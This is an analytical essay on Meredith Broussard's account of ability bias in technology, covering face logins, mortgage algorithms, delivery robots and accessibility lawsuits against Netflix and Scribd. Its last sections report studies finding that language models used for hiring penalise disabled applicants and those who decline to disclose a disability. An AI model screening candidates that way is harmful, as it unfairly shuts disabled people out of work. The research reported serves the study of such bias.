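# Meredith Broussard on disability, accessibility and ability bias in technology

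## Who is Meredith Broussard, and what does she mean by ability bias?

Meredith Broussard is an American data journalist, a reporter who works with code and statistics, and a professor at New York University (NYU). She writes about software that fails people or discriminates against them. She trained as a computer scientist and, according to NYU's profile *Meredith Broussard*, wrote software at Bell Labs and the MIT Media Lab and edited features for the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. She left computer science for journalism, and in The Good Robot's podcast interview *Why Sexism, Racism and Ableism in Tech are 'More than a Glitch'*, she described the field she had left as sexist and racist, with a lot of harassment. Her book *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) dealt with the limits of what computers can do. She said the public conversations that followed kept returning to race, gender and disability,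 and led to *More Than a Glitch: Confronting Race, Gender, and Ability Bias in Tech* (2023).

Ability bias means technology that works worse for disabled people, or shuts them out, because its makers had non-disabled users in mind. On the podcast, Broussard gave the example of a bank that lets customers log in by showing their face to a camera. Someone with atypical features, a facial wound or a recent operation may not match what the software treats as a normal face, and so be unable to access their own money. This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it. Ableism is a broader term for all kinds of prejudice and discrimination against disabled people, including the habit of treating non-disabled bodies and minds as the standard.

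The sixth of the book's eleven chapters, "Ability and Technology", covers disability. According to Sim's (2024) chapter-by-chapter review, *Meredith Broussard, More Than a Glitch*, chapter 1 gives the definitions and chapter 2 explains machine learning. Chapters on facial recognition, criminal justice and school grading come before the one on disability, and chapters on gender, medicine and Broussard's own cancer diagnosis follow it. The last two chapters present remedies, chiefly new regulation and algorithmic audits, which examine a system's inputs, outputs and code to find whom it fails. Chapter 6 consists mostly of cases, including Apple's arrangements for Deaf people in its shops. Readers therefore have to piece together Broussard's theory of ability bias from the opening chapters, where most of her examples concern race.

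### The argument of the title

Broussard uses "glitch" to mean a temporary blip that is unexpected and quick to fix. She contrasts it with a bug, which the net.wars review *More Than a Glitch* describes as a more substantial fault that makes software fail. When a product turns out to treat some people worse than others, its makers tend to call the fault a glitch. Broussard (2023) rejects the word in *Splitting the Cookie*, an essay adapted from her book. She argues that racism, sexism and ableism are in technology from the beginning because they are in the society that supplies its makers and its data, and that no quick code update will remove them.

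One of Broussard's examples is Google's image software, which labelled pictures of Black men as gorillas. Google apologised for a mistake and then, Broussard told The Good Robot, deleted "gorilla" from the set of possible labels. This prevented the software from repeating the insult but didn't fix whatever had caused the mislabelling.

The example she uses most is an automatic soap dispenser. In a video from 2017, the dispenser releases soap for a light-skinned man but not for Chukwuemeka Afigbo, who is dark-skinned, until Afigbo holds a white paper towel under the sensor. Broussard supposes that light-skinned engineers tried the device on their own hands and assumed it would work for everybody. She does not suspect malice. The same thing can easily happen with disability. A team of sighted people who test an app by looking at it will not notice that it makes no sense through a screen reader,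 the software that turns on-screen content into speech or braille.

However, Broussard also writes that the most minimal testing by a more varied team would have caught the dispenser's fault, which makes the fault sound easy to fix. Her claim holds up better as an explanation of where such faults come from than as a description of each one. A better sensor would fix one dispenser, but as long as companies test products only on whoever happens to be in the room, they will go on selling things that fail everyone else.

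Some individual faults are also expensive to fix. When computer memory was costly, programmers stored gender as a single binary digit, which saved space and matched what most people believed about gender in the 1950s. In Undark's *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias* (2023), Broussard points out that schools, banks and insurers still run systems from that period, and that newer programs have to exchange data with them. The old format therefore constrains newer software too. NYU spent several years and millions of dollars updating its student records, partly so that students could change their recorded gender without phoning customer service.

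### Technochauvinism

Broussard coined the word technochauvinism for the belief that computational solutions are superior to all others. She adds that anyone who thinks computers are better than people is really claiming that the people who program computers are better than other people. Technochauvinists usually also believe that a decision made by mathematics must be neutral. This second belief matters most for bias, because a manager who thinks a system is neutral has no reason to check whom it fails.

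In getAbstract's interview *The Technologies Are Not As Robust As Anybody Imagines*, Broussard recalls reading about a school district that could not find enough bus drivers. Instead of raising their pay, it invested in an algorithm to redraw the bus routes, and children ended up spending hours on the bus. Broussard does not want to go back to a time before video calls. Her fairly mild alternative to technochauvinism is to use the right tool for the task, which will sometimes be a computer and sometimes a book in the hands of a child on a parent's lap.

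As part of her argument, Broussard writes that many people who insist that computers are superior are trying to sell one, while others hope for status or are simply enthusiastic. That may well be true, but a seller's motive does not settle whether the product works. Her list of things that algorithms cannot do, which includes detecting hate speech sufficiently well, recognising faces effectively and grading essays, does not settle it either, because it dates from early 2023 and such judgements quickly go out of date.

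Her stronger objections apply even to software that works well. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI* (2023), the interviewer asked about programs that predict students' grades. Broussard answered that she wants to believe in the possibility of change, and that sorting students in advance defeats the purpose of teaching them.

### Mathematical and social fairness

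Broussard's argument rests on a distinction between mathematical and social fairness, which she draws from her childhood. She and her younger brother used to fight over the last cookie. In arithmetic, each child gets 50 per cent, but a real cookie breaks into a big half and a little half, and the two would start fighting again. When she wanted peace, she would offer to let her brother choose that evening's television programme if she could have the big half, and he would agree. The division was unequal, but both of them thought it fair. Broussard calls the even split mathematically fair and the bargain socially fair, and she holds that computers can calculate only mathematical fairness.

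The claim is open to an obvious objection when put that strongly, because a program could find this trade if it were given numbers for how much each child values the cookie and the television. But the program could not decide whether those are the right things to count, or whether a deal between an older sister and a much younger brother is fair at all. Broussard notices the problem of fairness herself, and remarks that the power between the two children is a small model of power elsewhere.

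Broussard also makes the point more precisely. She told getAbstract that mathematicians have several definitions of fairness, and that anyone who evaluates a system must choose which one to aim for. Developers of cancer detection software face a similar choice, because they have to set it to lean towards either false alarms or missed tumours. Broussard thinks it right to prefer false alarms, though they send healthy people into rounds of further tests. Calculation can't determine how many needless tests are worth one tumour found early. On this reading, she is claiming that people have to choose the standard of fairness a computer applies, which is harder to dispute than the slogan.

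The distinction between equal and fair treatment matters for disability because treating disabled people fairly often means treating them unequally. If every student gets ninety minutes for an exam, the time is equal, but a blind student who listens to the questions through a screen reader may need longer to have the same chance as the others. A computer can easily give the extra time once someone has decided that the student is entitled to it.

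### Machine learning and the mortgage example

Broussard explains machine learning, the method behind most current AI, in deliberately plain terms. Developers gather a lot of data about the past and run a program that finds mathematical patterns in it. The resulting set of patterns is called a model. Developers then use the model to make predictions or decisions about new cases, or to generate new text and images. A lender's records, for instance, might include each applicant's income, debts and length of employment, along with the outcome of the loan. If lenders treated some groups unfairly in the past, their records contain that pattern, and the model will reproduce it. This can happen even if the records don't list race, because in a segregated city a person's address often indicates their race.

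Her evidence is an investigation by The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that reports on technology. Martinez and Kirchner, in *The secret bias hidden in mortgage-approval algorithms*, examined more than two million applications for conventional home loans in the United States in 2019. They compared applicants of colour with similar white applicants and found that lenders were more likely to refuse them, by these margins:

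| Applicants | Greater likelihood of refusal |
|---|---|
| Latino | 40% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 50% |
| Native American | 70% |
| Black | 80% |

These figures are relative. If lenders refused ten in every hundred white applicants, an 80 per cent greater likelihood of refusal would mean they refuse about eighteen in every hundred comparable Black applicants.

How much the comparison proves depends on what "similar" covers. The mortgage industry had long maintained that financial differences explained the gap. The Markup reports that Martinez spent more than a year on the analysis and compared people who were alike on 17 factors. Inman's *Deep dive into mortgage data claims glaring racial disparities* (2021) names two of them, the applicant's debt relative to income and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Those are serious controls, and the gap remained after applying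 them. The important omission is credit scores, which the investigation could not control for because the public federal mortgage records leave them out. Differences in credit scores may explain some of the gap.

A second problem is that the investigation did not measure the effect of algorithms alone. Broussard told The Good Robot that mortgage-approval *algorithms* were 40 to 80 per cent more likely to deny borrowers of colour, because the data fed into them reflected residential segregation and redlining, the practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods. But The Markup counted the decisions of lenders, who use both software and loan officers. Its figures do not separate the two or show what data trained any model. Models that had learned from redlining would produce refusals like these, but so would prejudiced loan officers. Applicants cannot tell which was responsible. In WCCB Charlotte's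 *The Secret Bias Hidden In Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, Crystal Marie McDaniels was two days from signing when her loan officer called to say that the deal would not close, despite her high credit score and roughly six-figure income. McDaniels could say only that it "seemed like" an algorithm was rejecting the loan, which the lender eventually cleared. The mortgage figures are good evidence of an unequal outcome, but only suggestive evidence that algorithms trained on biased data caused it, which is what Broussard needs to show.

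Broussard's practical rule does not depend on the mortgage case being conclusive. Fabian Lütz, reviewing the book, quotes her advice that developers should not use data from an unequal system to build models for important social decisions unless they make sure the models don't perpetuate the inequality. Others have applied this reasoning to disability. Shew (2024), in *Disability Concerns for Our Collective Futures*, cites Broussard among others when she warns that language models draw on existing writing about disabled people, which is ableist and written by non-disabled authors.

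### The medical and social models of disability

Whether a product can be biased against disabled people depends on how one defines disability. The medical model places the problem in the person's body or mind. On this view, a wheelchair user cannot enter a building because her legs do not work, and the remedy is treatment or a device that makes up for the defect. The social model, which British disability activists worked out in the 1970s, places the problem in the barriers. She cannot enter because the architect put steps at the door, and the remedy is a ramp. Defenders of the social model distinguish impairment, a fact about a body, from disability, which is what a badly arranged world adds to it.

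Broussard's argument relies on the social model. In the bank login example, the medical model locates the problem in the customer's face, while the social model locates it in a system whose makers allowed for too narrow a range of faces. Only the social model holds anyone at the bank responsible. Her advice on testing also looks for the problem in the technology. She suggests trying a social media feed with a screen reader, which makes it easy to understand why a blind person might be unable to take part.

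Critics of the social model object that some of what makes an impairment hard, such as pain or fatigue, would remain in a world without barriers. This is a fair point about disability in general, but it weakens Broussard's argument less, because she writes about the products people make and needs to claim only that designers cause a good deal of exclusion.

Broussard told The Good Robot that disability was one of the subjects she had to learn most about for the book. She felt she understood race and gender but "didn't know that much about disability". She credited the "scholars and activists and regular folks" who shared their experiences with her, though she didn't name any of them in the interview. The idea that struck her most was the curb-cut effect, the claim that features made for disabled people, such as ramps cut into kerbs, also help many others.

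Broussard seems to have said little about disability or accessibility since her 2023 book and the interviews she gave about it. The 2024 and 2025 pieces on her NYU profile are about cancer screening, audits of medical algorithms, racial injustice and the political influence of technology companies, and none has disability in its title.

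## How does technology shut disabled people out, and what has the law done about it?

One of the main cases in Broussard's chapter on disability is that of Richard Dahan, a Deaf man who worked at an Apple Store in Maryland. In a 2021 *New York Times* report, reprinted in the NZ Herald, Dahan said he had struggled for six years because his manager refused to provide a sign-language interpreter for his conversations with customers. He typed to them on an iPad instead. Some customers refused to deal with him, and when he reported this, the manager told him that was their right. Dahan asked the reporters whether that would be acceptable if the customers had objected to a person of colour. He eventually got an interpreter, but he said that by then senior managers saw him as a complainer and would not promote him.

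Apple would not discuss individual employees, but said in a general statement that it was committed to an inclusive workplace and investigated every concern. The report does not include the manager's account, so the details come only from Dahan.

According to getAbstract's summary of the book, Dahan also started #AppleToo, a campaign that collected complaints from Apple's staff. This appears to be wrong. Allyn (2021), in *Apple Fires #AppleToo Leader as Part of Leak Probe*, names two other employees, Janneke Parrish and Cher Scarlett, as its leaders, and MacRumors' *Apple Executive Addresses Recent Employee Concerns in Internal Video* credits a group of employees. More than 500 people sent the campaign accounts of verbal abuse, sexual harassment, retaliation and discrimination, but these covered so many subjects that they are weak evidence about disability in particular. In the internal video,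 Apple's head of retail and personnel advised staff with concerns to talk to their managers, which would have done little for Dahan, or to the personnel department.

### Was the iPad to blame?

Dahan's case is an odd example for a book about biased technology, because the iPad worked as its makers intended. Sim reads Broussard as arguing that relying too much on technology can limit accessibility even when a company means well. Typing is slow, and for many Deaf Americans written English is a second language after American Sign Language, which has its own grammar. If Dahan's account is right, his manager treated a device that allowed some communication as enough to replace an interpreter. One could call this technochauvinism, though the manager may simply have wanted to save money, and ability bias has little to do with it.

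Apple also knew how to do better. In 2019 it began offering customers interpreters at its flagship shop in Washington, D.C., where 9to5Mac reported that more than thirty employees were Deaf or hard of hearing. In February 2021, according to G3ict (2021), Apple extended the service to hundreds of shops in eleven countries. Deaf customers could then book an interpreter for free, while Dahan said he had to fight for one as an employee. Apple also offers interpreters to job applicants who need them for interviews. So the failure in Maryland looks like a management failure. Managers could have removed the barrier, mostly by providing an interpreter from the start, but also by backing Dahan against customers.

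Broussard does give Apple credit for its products. Lütz lists the VoiceOver screen reader among the chapter's examples of useful technology, along with automatic captions, transcripts and newspaper sites that read articles aloud. VoiceOver comes with every iPhone and lets people navigate the screen with gestures. But it can only read out what an app's developers have made readable, and many developers don't make the effort.

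### Delivery robots

In May 2020 the Californian city of Mountain View voted to let Starship Technologies operate its delivery robots on the city's streets. The robots resemble large cool boxes on wheels, and customers order through an app. Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer and disability rights advocate, writes in *The robots occupying our sidewalks* (2020) that she thought deliveries without human contact could be useful to blind people during the pandemic. But when she tried the app with the VoiceOver screen reader, it did not work.

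This is a much clearer example of ability bias than the iPad. Starship had built a service that blind people might especially want, but a blind customer could not order from it. The fix is usually routine work for developers, who label each button in the code and then try to place an order with the screen reader on.

Girma's encounter with the robot is better known. getAbstract's summary mentions reports of robots making life harder for disabled people, for instance by blocking the path of a blind woman and her guide dog. Girma's own account differs a little. She and her dog, Mylo, had overtaken the robot, and she wondered how it would react to a disabled pedestrian. About ten feet further on, she stopped and turned round. The robot halted about a foot from Mylo's nose. She waited for it to back away, and when it didn't, she walked round it. The robot was right to stop, but its designers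 had apparently not given it a good way to move out of someone's path afterwards. Girma points out that she could step aside only because she has full mobility.

In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street when she found a Starship robot on the kerb ramp she needed. To get out of the traffic, she forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway. The university paused its trial of the robots. According to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*, they apparently waited on the ramps before crossing. Wheeled robots need ramps for the same reason wheelchairs do, and Girma notes that disabled activists had to protest and invoke the law to get those ramps built.

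Ackerman's case is the stronger evidence because the danger was real and the fault was predictable. Anyone who uses a wheelchair could have told the engineers not to park a robot on a ramp. Starship could have programmed the robots to wait to one side, and the university could have required this before the trial began.

The problem recurred in September 2025, when another company's robot blocked a woman on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, according to Failure First, a blog that catalogues robot accidents. The pavement was too narrow for her to pass and the kerb was too high for her to get down. These individual incidents don't show how common the problem is, which would require a count of journeys and blockages.

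Companies have become more attentive, at least in public. Starship writes in *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) that it contacts disability organisations when it launches in a new place and has improved its robots as a result. Gioino reports in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (2026) that Coco, a competitor, will use its robots to warn blind pedestrians of hazards on the pavement. These warnings could be useful, but they do not help wheelchair users for whom the robots themselves are a hazard.

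### Language and inspiration porn

Broussard also criticises how technology companies talk about disabled people. According to getAbstract's summary, she objects to "hearing-impaired" because it can make Deaf people feel broken when they only differ from the users a company has in mind. Many Deaf people share this objection because they do not see deafness as a fault. They capitalise "Deaf" to show that they belong to a community with its own language.

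Usage is less settled than this suggests. One of the organisations that sued Netflix over captions, in a case Broussard admires, called itself the Western Massachusetts Association of the Deaf and Hearing Impaired. Defenders of the social model also use "impairment" as a neutral word. It is sensible to ask people what they prefer to be called, but this takes a company so little effort that it is weak evidence of a commitment to accessibility. A firm can correct every word on its website and still leave its videos without captions.

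Broussard also objects to how companies use pictures of disabled people. Stella Young, an Australian comedian and journalist who used a wheelchair, popularised the term "inspiration porn" for images that present disabled people as inspiring merely for getting on with their lives, in order to make non-disabled people feel better. Young said in a 2014 talk that smiling at a flight of stairs had never turned it into a ramp. According to getAbstract, Broussard applies the idea to companies that advertise their inclusiveness with pictures of disabled people although their products are rarely accessible.

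"Rarely" is unfair to Apple, and not every such advertisement fits Young's description. In a profile on Apple's website, a shop worker with a guide dog recalls that when he first heard the slogan "Designed for Everyone", he thought it was impossible. He says VoiceOver, which lets him read his screens, helped change his mind. The profile is promotional, but a blind reader can also learn something from it about what the product does. One fair way to judge such material is by whether the people pictured can use the product.

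### What the Netflix case decided

When companies don't remove barriers themselves, disabled Americans can sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990. Title III forbids private businesses to discriminate in any "place of public accommodation", such as a shop, cinema or hotel. Congress passed the Act before there were commercial websites, so courts have had to decide whether a website can count as one.

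Broussard treats two lawsuits as turning points. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *More than a Glitch Quotes*, she writes that the National Association of the Deaf "successfully sued" Netflix for failing to caption its streaming videos. She describes the decision as the first in which a federal court affirmed that the ADA applies to internet-based businesses. The association got what it wanted, but mostly through a settlement.

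The association, the Massachusetts group and a deaf subscriber filed the suit in June 2011. Netflix asked for judgment on the pleadings, which means it argued that they would lose even if everything in their complaint were true. In *Netflix Motion for Judgement Denied*, Ponsor (2012), the federal judge in Massachusetts, went through the company's arguments in turn.

Netflix argued that a website is not a place of public accommodation. Ponsor relied on a 1994 appeal ruling that it would be irrational to protect people who buy a service in an office but not those who buy the same service by telephone or post. He saw no reason to treat the internet differently. Netflix also pointed out that people watch its films at home. Ponsor replied that the Act covers the services *of* a public accommodation, not only services provided *in* one, since otherwise businesses that serve customers at home, such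 as plumbers and pizza delivery services, would be exempt.

Third, Netflix argued that it could not add captions without the copyright owners' permission. Ponsor thought this might be true, but left it for a later stage, when there would be evidence about Netflix's contracts. He rejected the argument that a newer law on captions for online video had displaced the ADA, because a company could obey both. He also left open whether captioning everything would impose an "undue burden", which the ADA accepts as a defence. He therefore never decided whether Netflix had discriminated against anyone.

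Four months later the two sides settled. In the *Netflix Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2012), Netflix denied the allegations but promised captions or subtitles on its whole American streaming catalogue by the end of September 2014. From 2016 it had to caption new titles within seven days of their release. It also agreed to pay $755,000 in legal fees and costs, and $40,000 to help the association monitor its progress. At the time of the settlement, captions or subtitles were already available for 82 per cent of the hours that Americans streamed. That figure somewhat overstates how much of the catalogue was captioned, because a few popular series account for many hours. The final target mattered because it counted titles, and so included obscure films that could still lack captions.

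Broussard's "first" is also too broad. The National Association of the Deaf's *Federal District Court in Massachusetts First in Country to Hold* (2012) claims only that this was the first court to apply the ADA to "website-only businesses". Ponsor cited a 2006 ruling in a case that blind customers brought over the website of Target, which also has physical stores.

Within weeks, a federal court in California reached the opposite conclusion from his about the same Netflix service (Vu, 2012). The Ninth Circuit upheld that result in *Donald Cullen v. Netflix* (2015), holding that the ADA requires some connection to "an actual physical place" and that Netflix, having none, is not subject to the Act. The decision is not binding precedent, but it applies an earlier decision that is. In 2019 the same court allowed a blind man's claim against Domino's to proceed because the company's website and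 app connect customers to its restaurants. In the western states, then, a blind customer can use the ADA against a pizza chain's website but not against a business that exists only online.

Deaf viewers in California got captions despite the ruling, because Netflix had promised in the settlement to provide them nationwide.

### Scribd and the screen reader

Broussard's other turning point is the National Federation of the Blind's case against Scribd, a subscription library of books and documents. Blind subscribers could not read its collection with a screen reader. The federation sued in Vermont in 2014, with Girma among its lawyers. Scribd argued, as Netflix had, that the ADA does not cover a business without physical premises. In March 2015 the judge rejected this argument and let the case continue. The two sides settled later that year, and Scribd agreed to make its service accessible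 by the end of 2017.

Broussard writes that Girma's team and the federation "won their battle" and secured access to the library for the 61 million Americans with disabilities. They won an important argument about the law, but the case, like the one against Netflix, ended without a trial or a finding that the company had discriminated. The number is also much too large. It is an estimate of all disabled people in the United States, which is how Girma uses it in her article on robots. Most of them do not need a screen reader, and a wheelchair user with good eyesight, for example, could read Scribd before the lawsuit.

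### The law in 2026

Lawsuits make services accessible one company at a time, and only after disabled people have spent years without them. Governments have since tried to set standards in advance. In April 2024 the US Justice Department issued a rule requiring the websites and apps of state and local governments, including public universities, to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, version 2.1, level AA. This international technical standard requires, among other things, text descriptions of images, captions on videos and pages that work without a mouse. The original deadlines were April 2026 for governments serving 50,000 people or more and April 2027 for smaller ones. Shortly before the first deadline, the department postponed them to April 2027 and April 2028.

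The rule does not apply to private companies, so it does not settle the courts' disagreement over whether a website is a place. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, avoids that problem by listing the products and services it covers, among them smartphones, cash machines, online shops, consumer banking, e-books and access to television and streaming services. The Act exempts very small service businesses and allows a defence of disproportionate burden. EU member states are responsible for enforcement, so the Act's effect will depend a good deal on how actively they pursue it.

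Most popular websites still fail basic accessibility tests. WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, uses automated software to check the home pages of a million popular sites every year. In 2025, 94.8 per cent of them had detectable failures of the guidelines, down from 97.8 per cent in 2019, and the pages averaged 51 errors each. A page with an error may still be usable, so these figures don't measure how many sites shut disabled people out. The software also misses many faults that a person using a screen reader would notice at once.

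In *A framework for making tech more accessible to all* (Brisbin, 2026), Jutta Treviranus, who directs a research centre on inclusive design in Toronto, blames slow progress on economies of scale. She argues that companies invest in what many customers want, even if a few need something else far more. This is convincing for specialised equipment but less so for websites, where the two most common faults are cheap to fix. WebAIM most often finds text too faint against its background, followed by images without descriptions.

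Lainey Feingold, a disability rights lawyer, puts more weight on habit. She wants organisations to ask whom something will exclude before they buy or publish it. Her view is close to Broussard's explanation of the soap dispenser. It also fits the web figures better, because if a fault is cheap to fix but still appears on most home pages, probably nobody looked for it.

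## Does ability bias in algorithms work like race and gender bias?

Broussard explains ability, race and gender bias in the same way. "Tech is racist and sexist and ableist because the world is so," she writes in a passage that readers have posted on Goodreads. She attributes the bias partly to design teams, since designers design for themselves, as she told The Good Robot, and partly to data that reflect past inequality.

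These are separate problems. A varied team might have caught the faulty soap dispenser, but the same team could still train a lending model on decades of unfair decisions. Both problems also affect disabled people, though neither works quite as it does for race and gender. Her example of the bank's face login shows the difference.

### The bank login in numbers

In an invented example, a bank has 100,000 customers, 500 of whom have faces that its login software treats as atypical. The software wrongly rejects 40 per cent of those 500 (200 customers) and 1 per cent of everyone else (995 customers). It still accepts 98.8 per cent of customers overall, so the bank would probably be pleased with it.

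Testing might not change the bank's mind. A random test of 1,000 customers would include about five people with atypical faces, and the login would reject about two of them. It would also reject about ten other people, so the bank would have little reason to notice a pattern. To include 100 people with atypical faces, the bank would have to test about 20,000 customers at random. By contrast, if the login rejected 40 per cent of women, a test of 1,000 people would show it at once.

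A more varied team would help less than Broussard's explanation suggests. If one person in 200 has an atypical face, a team of twenty has about a one in ten chance of including such a person. Women on a team are likely to notice when a product fails women, but a wheelchair user could easily miss that a camera fails people with facial burns.

An engineer whose only target is the overall score also has a bad incentive to ignore the smaller group. Halving the error rate for those 500 customers would save 100 of them from rejection, but cutting everyone else's error rate from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent would save about 300.

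This can happen even if the bank has never treated anyone badly. The mortgage records may contain unfair decisions, whereas the bank's pictures contain too few atypical faces. Such gaps also cause racial bias. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) point out in *Disability, Bias, and AI* that a system trained without pictures of dark-skinned people will fail to recognise them, and that one trained without wheelchair users may not recognise them as pedestrians.

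They also describe a closer parallel to the mortgage case. In 2019 HireVue sold software that rated job candidates from their speech, tone of voice and facial movements in video interviews. HireVue worked with large employers to base its model of a successful worker on people each employer had already rewarded and promoted. If an employer had rarely promoted anyone with a speech disorder, the model would be unlikely to rate such a candidate well.

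The harm from a wrong rejection depends on what the customer can do next. Broussard said that face recognition on her phone fails half the time, but this is no great problem because she can type a code. She wants banks to keep tellers and customer service staff so that customers also have an alternative. Her interviewer mentioned that companies such as Revolut were lobbying against a requirement for human oversight of face logins because of the cost. Broussard replied that a little friction can be protective. A passcode is much cheaper than a teller and would turn most of the 200 lockouts into minor annoyances.

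### Where the comparison strains

Broussard's example groups people whom the software may fail for different reasons. If someone was born with an unusual face, the software may not detect the features it was built to find. A customer with a fresh wound may have logged in without trouble for years, but she no longer matches her stored picture. She would not appear on any list of disabled customers, and the login may work for her again by next month.

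Whittaker and colleagues point out that disability covers a vast number of conditions. Some come and go over a lifetime or even within a day, and many are invisible. They argue that adding a "disability" category to a dataset will not ensure that disabled people are represented, and may require more surveillance of them. Even an accurate figure for a group can hide large differences within it. In the invented bank, the 40 per cent error rate could mean that the login rejects 30 per cent of 400 people and 80 per cent of the other 100.

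Whittaker and colleagues acknowledge that race and gender are not tidy categories either. Disability differs from them in degree, but the difference makes ability bias harder to test for. Researchers can compare how well a system recognises lighter and darker faces, which simplifies race but finds real faults. They have no similar scale for comparing people who are blind, autistic or in chronic pain.

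Many disabled people also have good reasons not to tell a company about their disability. Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What Is the Point of Fairness?*, note that people choose strategically whether and how to disclose, so the data will be inconsistent even when someone tries to collect it.

Treviranus, who directs the inclusive design centre in Toronto, doubts that complete data would be enough. For decades she has asked people what they need to thrive and participate fully. In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, she describes plotting their answers as a "human starburst". About 80 per cent of the points fall in the central 20 per cent of the space, and the rest are scattered across the remainder. Disabled people's needs tend to be at the edges, far from the average and from one another. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (2024), she argues that even if training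 data represented disabled people proportionally, "the machine will still side with the statistically average".

The bank's arithmetic helps to explain why. Training usually means adjusting a model to reduce its total error across all the examples. If one example in 200 shows an atypical face, an exactly proportional share, those faces have very little effect on the total. Developers can collect more than a proportional share of rare examples or give each one more weight, but they have to know which cases are rare and have enough of them for the model to learn from.

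Treviranus once tested models meant to guide self-driving vehicles with footage of a friend who often pushes herself backwards in a wheelchair. According to Whittaker and colleagues, who retell the story, all the models would have run her over. The developers told Treviranus that the models were immature, but when she later tested improved versions, they made the same mistake with greater confidence. Treviranus presumes they had learned that wheelchairs usually move forwards.

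This anecdote about unnamed models dates from 2018 or earlier and is weak evidence about the cars now on the road. It does show how more data about typical wheelchair users could make a system more certain about an atypical one. Whittaker and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no amount of additional data can solve the problem. Footage of people travelling backwards might well have solved this one, though someone would first have had to think of collecting it.

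Treviranus also overstates her case when she writes that statistical findings are wrong for people at the edges. Someone can be far from the average in one respect but close to it in the one that matters. A wheelchair user's face, for instance, is no harder to recognise than anyone else's.

### Is fairness the right aim?

Bennett and Keyes think the usual approach to fairness in computer science ignores who has power over whom. Computer scientists often call a system fair if two cases that differ only in disability get the same result. If the results differ, they improve the data or the algorithm.

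The first example is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and behaviour. Doctors have tended to overlook autism in girls and in children from ethnic minorities, so software that learns from existing diagnoses may overlook them too. A developer concerned with fairness would add more of these children to the data. Bennett and Keyes ask instead whether an earlier diagnosis helps the child at all, given the stigma and harmful therapies that may follow, and why psychiatrists alone should decide who counts as autistic.

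Bennett and Keyes's other example is software that describes the world to blind people. Such systems recognise household objects less well in poorer and non-Western homes, and better data could reduce this gap. But they also worry that the software moves judgement from the blind person to a commercial product, and that its usefulness could help justify surveillance technology.

The argument is more convincing about diagnosis than about apps for blind people. A child has little control over a diagnosis, and more accurate software would not give her more, whereas a blind adult can decide whether an app's help is worth its drawbacks. In both cases, Bennett and Keyes show that equal accuracy is not enough to justify using a system. Broussard objects to predicting students' grades on similar grounds.

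### Recent evidence from hiring

Most recent research on disability bias in AI concerns language models, often in hiring. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 29 models on invented applicants for 177 American occupations. Each CV stated the applicant's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants. They then estimated how much each characteristic affected the choice when qualifications were equal, and compared the results with those of 169 earlier experiments on human employers.

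| Applicants | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more often | 13% more often |
| Black, compared with White | 32% less often | 9% more often |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% less often | 6% less often |

The model figures are for the 20 systems that had gone through post-training, in which developers adapt a model to follow instructions and human norms. The comparison with people is rough, because employers decided whether to respond to an application, while the models had to choose one of two. One American experiment found that employers applied a smaller penalty for disability, of 26 per cent. Even so, the models penalised disabled applicants much less than employers did. Disability was also the only one of the three characteristics that lowered an applicant's chances on average.

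This fits badly with Broussard's view that computers reproduce the status quo. If the models had simply copied employers, they would have penalised Black applicants as well. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released over three years and found that racial bias in hiring reversed between generations.

Wang and colleagues trace the difference to post-training. In ten pairs of models that differed only in this stage, it increased the advantages of women and Black applicants about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disability. Before post-training, the models showed little bias, but qualifications also barely affected their choices. They may have been choosing nearly at random, so the result does not show that ordinary internet text had taught them little prejudice.

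One model family, Olmo-3, has fully public training data. In its safety post-training data, Wang and colleagues found that examples supporting the equality of disabled people were 34 per cent rarer than those about gender and 40 per cent rarer than those about race. They didn't retrain a model with more such examples, so the shortage is a plausible but unproven cause. If they are right, developers who were trying to make their models fair gave less thought to disability. That would support Broussard's explanation about teams more than her explanation about data.

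Applicants can't necessarily protect themselves by staying silent. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave five models sets of three otherwise identical candidates. One said he had a disability, another said he had none, and the third declined to answer. Across 102,000 samples, every model most often picked the candidate who said he had none. GPT-4o mini chose the candidate who declined to answer less often than the one who disclosed a disability.

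These models were small and have since been superseded, and the test exaggerates the effect of disability because the candidates differed in nothing else. An employer could also avoid this problem by not giving the model the answers. Still, the result suggests that a right not to disclose protects candidates less if the software counts non-disclosure against them.

For *ABLEIST* (2025), Phutane, Jung and colleagues had six language models write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers, nearly all about candidates who were blind or autistic or who had cerebral palsy. They found at least one ableist harm in 99.7 per cent of the conversations about disabled candidates, and widely used safety filters flagged none.

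The 99.7 per cent figure depends on a broad definition. The definition includes a manager wondering whether parents would accept a blind teacher, a doubt that could easily lose the teacher a job. It also includes the remark that with the right tools disabled people "can be just as productive as anyone else", which many readers would find harmless. Factual mistakes are easier to agree on. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) compared ordinary questions with versions that mentioned a disability, across 21 models, and found that the models made more factual errors when a disability was mentioned.

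### Auditing without asking who is disabled

Broussard's main remedy is the algorithmic audit. She has worked with ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and describes its approach. ORCAA first asks what it means for an algorithm to work, then how it could fail and for whom. At the invented bank, the answer to the first question might be that 98.8 per cent of customers can log in. An auditor would find the 500 only by asking the second question and thinking of facial differences.

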